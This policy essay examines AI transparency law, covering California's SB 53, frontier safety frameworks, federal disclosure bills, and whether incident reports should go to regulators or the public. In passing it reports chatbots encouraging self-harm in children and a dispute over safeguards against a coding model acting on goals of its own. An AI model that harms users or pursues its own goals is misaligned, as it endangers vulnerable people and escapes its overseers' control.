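*Trust but Verify* is more useful for explaining the aim of SB 53 than for showing that the law works. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": legislating too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting too long may leave people unprotected. California responds by letting companies design their own safety practices, making them publish the evidence, and having officials check it. The report says the state still needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested.

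Large developers published frameworks under the law. Anthropic released its SB 53 framework in December 2025, shortly before the deadline. A dispute two months later showed how the duty to follow a published framework can work. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on goals of its own, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

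Because of SB 53, the watchdog could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law and not just a promise. But the law lets each company write its own framework, so a company that fears such complaints has a reason to make its next version vaguer. Officials could limit this by asking for thresholds and safeguards that outsiders can test. Ziosi and colleagues say California has to decide early how detailed the frameworks should be.

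European rules may also be affecting what companies write. Google's safety framework now covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks the Code of Practice names. Wan and colleagues treat this as evidence that the Code has influenced what companies disclose, though they think it had not yet changed how much they disclose.

### Proposals in Congress

In December 2025, Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, James Lankford and Chris Coons wrote to eight AI companies asking for more openness about the risks of chatbots. Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025) says the senators cited reports of chatbots encouraging suicidal thoughts and self-harm in children. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Britt, they called system cards "the closest equivalent to nutrition labels for AI models".

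Nine months later the same four senators, two Republicans and two Democrats, followed their request with a bill. It would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, according to *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026), published on September 24. A press release carried by Targeted News Service calls it the AI Systems Transparency Act. The FTC fits the senators' concern with children because the agency protects consumers, whereas California's law addresses catastrophes.

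The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that takes a similar approach, would direct the FTC to write rules on what developers must publish about training data and algorithms. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the bill would cover a model if it had more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, had used more than 10²⁶ operations, or posed significant risks to security, civil rights or public health. Fully open-source models would be exempt. Counting users is a sensible addition, because a model that took little computing power to train can still give bad medical advice to millions of people.

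Another House proposal, the READ AI Models Act, also relies on companies' cooperation. Representative McBride's office says the bill would have NIST, the government's standards institute, design an optional template for reporting test results, similar to a nutrition label. This would make disclosure cheaper and results easier to compare. In Verrecchia's model, more sellers disclose when disclosure costs less, so the template could help with facts that customers want. It would do little for facts they don't want, and the experience with salad dressing suggests that the developers with the worst results would not use the template.

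Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). If AI does more and more of the research, each model could help build the next one faster, and governments might have much less time to respond than they expect. Ziosi and colleagues also say that California's law does not yet address this problem. Companies are unlikely to volunteer much about their use of AI in research, because customers have little reason to ask and the details would help rivals. METR could measure Anthropic's pace only because the company gave it access.

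Some lawmakers want to go beyond disclosure. A Senate draft would impose a "duty of care", requiring developers to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also override state AI laws. Its prospects looked poor in September. According to a Reuters story in 凤凰网's *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (2026), President Trump said the government already had the tools it needed to police technology companies, which suggested he would not sign new rules.

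Anthropic has also asked for a law, which would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). A company has reason to want such a law, because a rule that binds every developer stops openness from putting one of them at a disadvantage. A large company may also hope to shape the rule before someone else writes a stricter one.

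### Objections to mandates

Easterbrook and Fischel's worry that a mandate will cover the wrong facts applies strongly in a new field, where a number set by law can become outdated. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations seemed a reasonable way to identify the most capable models in 2023, but three years later a developer could build a powerful model with fewer. Congress could name the subjects companies must report on and let an agency update the details, as the House transparency bill does, though an agency can also fall behind or give in to the companies it regulates.

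Another objection is that companies may stop disclosing anything beyond what the law requires. Lawyers who once let engineers publish an interesting failure may decide that extra disclosure only creates liability. This is a real risk for incident reports, where the most useful details are often the most embarrassing. California reduces the risk by exempting the reports it receives from public records requests, which encourages companies to be candid with officials but leaves the public with less information.

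Companies also object to complying with different rules in different states. Dean Ball's draft law, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), offered federal transparency rules in exchange for a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a similar bipartisan draft from two House members, which would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and would stop states from regulating model development for three years. President Trump had already ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

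So far, differences between state laws add little to the burden of disclosing catastrophic risk. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours would usually meet both New York's deadline and California's 15-day deadline, and it could base its frameworks for both states on one document. California's law also allows the state to accept a report made under an equivalent federal rule. The burden would grow if 20 states defined an incident differently, or if one state required a company to publish information that another required it to keep secret.

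The stronger argument for a single federal rule is that a model's risks cross state borders, and neither Texas nor Ohio can read the reports that companies send to California. But a federal law could leave the public worse off if it overrides stronger state laws. Many advocacy groups therefore want Congress to set a minimum and let states add to it. Congress could also limit the override to subjects that the federal law covers. A federal law on catastrophic risk would then not override a state law on training data, such as California's AB 2013.

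### Public disclosure and reports to regulators

Much of the new information will go only to officials. Partnership on AI objects that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour disclosure "behind closed doors", which cannot create the trust that public information can.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-developed case for limited disclosure. It sorts information by who could act on it. Details of how a company builds its models, including those still in training, would go only to government. Test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. A developer would receive information only if it contributed its own, so that none could benefit from others' reports while hiding its own failures.

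With confidential reporting, a company might tell a government about a model it is still training, or share a near miss with rivals that have made the same mistake, even if it would never publish either. The agency receiving the reports could also compare them and notice a pattern that no company could see alone. If three developers each recorded one failure in the same outside firm's test software, they might treat it as bad luck, but someone with all three reports would check the software.

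The rule of reciprocity would shut out a developer that refuses to take part, but that developer may have the worst safety practices, and its users would lose warnings that could protect them. An agency could deal with this by sharing urgent warnings with everyone and keeping the more detailed analysis for contributors.

Kolt and colleagues also admit that their categories overlap. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably is both a safeguard and a way to build a better product, so a company could label it as commercial information and withhold it from the experts. Several of the researchers who proposed the plan worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from withholding its technical details from competitors. That is no reason to reject the plan, but someone other than the developers should decide what belongs in each category.

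The plan also places heavy demands on officials, since by its own standards a government body needs tight security, technical skill, legal authority and independence. An agency with weak security would become a target for spies, and one without technical skill could fail to understand an alarming report. Public disclosure depends less on any single reader, because thousands of researchers can examine a published test. If officials ignore a warning in it, journalists can ask why. Nobody outside could do that with the warnings about Silicon Valley Bank, because they were confidential.

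Who should receive a fact depends on who can use it and who could misuse it. Many people have legitimate reasons to see training compute, energy use and the results of risk tests, so a law should normally require companies to publish them. Companies should report an unpatched security hole first to the people who can fix it. The use of AI in research falls between these cases. Officials may need the detailed figures, while the public needs to know at least the overall pace and to be warned if it changes sharply.

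Incident reports could go to officials first and reach the public later. California's planned annual summary partly does this, but it would omit company names, and so few companies are large enough to have the full duties that this may remove most of the summary's value. If the state announced that it had received four incident reports in a year, a hospital would not know whether any concerned the model that drafts its letters. The state could instead publish each report after a fixed delay, such as 90 days, with the developer's name but without details that would help an attacker.
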